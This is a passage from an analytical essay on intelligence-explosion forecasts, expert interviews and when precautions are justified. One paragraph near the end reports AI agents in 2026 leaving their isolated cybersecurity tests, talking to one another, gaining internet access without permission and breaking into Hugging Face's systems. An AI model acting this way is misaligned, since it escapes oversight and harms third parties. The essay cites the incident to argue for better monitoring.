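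Erdil and Kokotajlo do disagree, since they were discussing the same event over the same period. Moving from 20 percent to 50 percent requires evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Moving from 10 percent to 50 percent requires evidence that is nine times as likely. The 2026 measurements are probably not that strong as evidence about acceleration.

Other forecasts from November 2026 can't go in the same ranking. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, but gives no probability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano sees a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. That forecast is about what AI could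 do, so it would be wrong if progress were very fast but fell short of that level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists six events that people may mean when they talk about timelines, from the arrival of some capability to the death of everyone. He gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a slightly under 50 percent chance, which is close to the AI Futures Project's estimate.

### What researchers said in interviews

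Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, but did not collect probabilities. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea of AI recursively improving itself, but 16 interviews included doubts about explosive growth, most often because of limited compute.

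At least 11 people must therefore have called automation a top risk while also expressing doubts about an explosion. Many of them thought that automation would amplify other dangers from AI, or that regulation and human understanding would fall behind, and neither of these problems requires an explosion.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they had personally seen earlier objections turn out to be wrong. Sceptics answered that companies have investors to impress, and some participants noted that researchers who believe in such a path tend to leave academia for those companies. Neither group's confidence is good evidence by itself.

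The counts are weak evidence about researchers in general. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and some were chosen because they had published on self-improvement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI experts are sensitive to selection and to the framing of questions. The framing was also a problem in these interviews, because the interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as each AI building a better one faster than the last time, "resulting in exponential growth". In exponential growth every doubling takes equally long, so participants may have had either steady or accelerating growth in mind.

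### Likelihood, research and precaution

How likely an intelligence explosion is, whether it deserves research, and whether it justifies precautions are separate questions. Research is most useful when the answer is uncertain, a study could change our estimate, and decisions depend on the result. The acceleration claim meets these conditions well, and would still do so at a credence of 0.2. A much higher credence could make research less valuable if little remained to find out.

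Whether a precaution is justified also depends on its cost and the size of the harm. Suppose a measure costs 1 unit and would prevent half of some harm. If the harm is 100 units, the measure is worth taking when the harm's probability is above 2 percent. If the harm is 3 units, the probability has to be above 67 percent. A credence of 0.35 could therefore justify one measure and not another.

This calculation uses the probability of the harm, which may be far lower than the probability of an explosion. Participants in METR's survey also estimated the probability of four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of COVID and the world's energy use halving or doubling in a year. The AI forecasters' median estimates were all above 18 percent, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5 percent. The two groups' estimates differed by a factor of at least 36 for these events, compared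 with 2.5 for rapid progress. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed that rapid progress had occurred, but the gap did not close. Better measurements of r would do little to settle that disagreement.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that a modest probability is enough to justify action when the possible harm is very large. Its example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The paper answers the objection that nobody has reliable probabilities for AI by arguing that doing nothing is also a choice, and that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed expert judgments.

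Another objection is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone could block anything by describing a large enough disaster. The paper answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true of many AI specialists' estimates, but less clearly of the superforecasters'. Ord and colleagues reply instead that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of ending the world, so it is as likely to prevent a catastrophe as to cause one, and the two possibilities cancel out. An intelligence explosion does have plausible ways of causing harm. But delaying AI would also do harm, for example by delaying medical cures, so a decision-maker has to weigh the harms of both.

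Timing is a reason to act early. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* argues that progress during an explosion would outpace normal policymaking, and that some safeguards take years to establish. It recommends preparing measures in advance and activating them as evidence appears. It acknowledges that governments could abuse these measures, for example by slowing down every company except a favoured one. Some researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues feared that limits set too early would block useful work, and that enforcing them might require unjustifiable surveillance.

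Some precautions make sense even if no explosion is coming. In 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation, communicated with one another, gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face's systems, which host AI models. Better monitoring of such agents would be worthwhile even at the present pace of progress. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that debates about AI safety should centre on an explosion at all. That seems right for monitoring and incident reports, but the probability of an explosion matters a great deal in deciding whether to pause AI development, which would be far more expensive.

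Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or substantially slow frontier development, while Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. According to Patel, Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that a 20 percent chance is already high enough to require a serious plan. But they disagree about how well future AI systems would treat people, so they might recommend different precautions even if they agreed on the odds.
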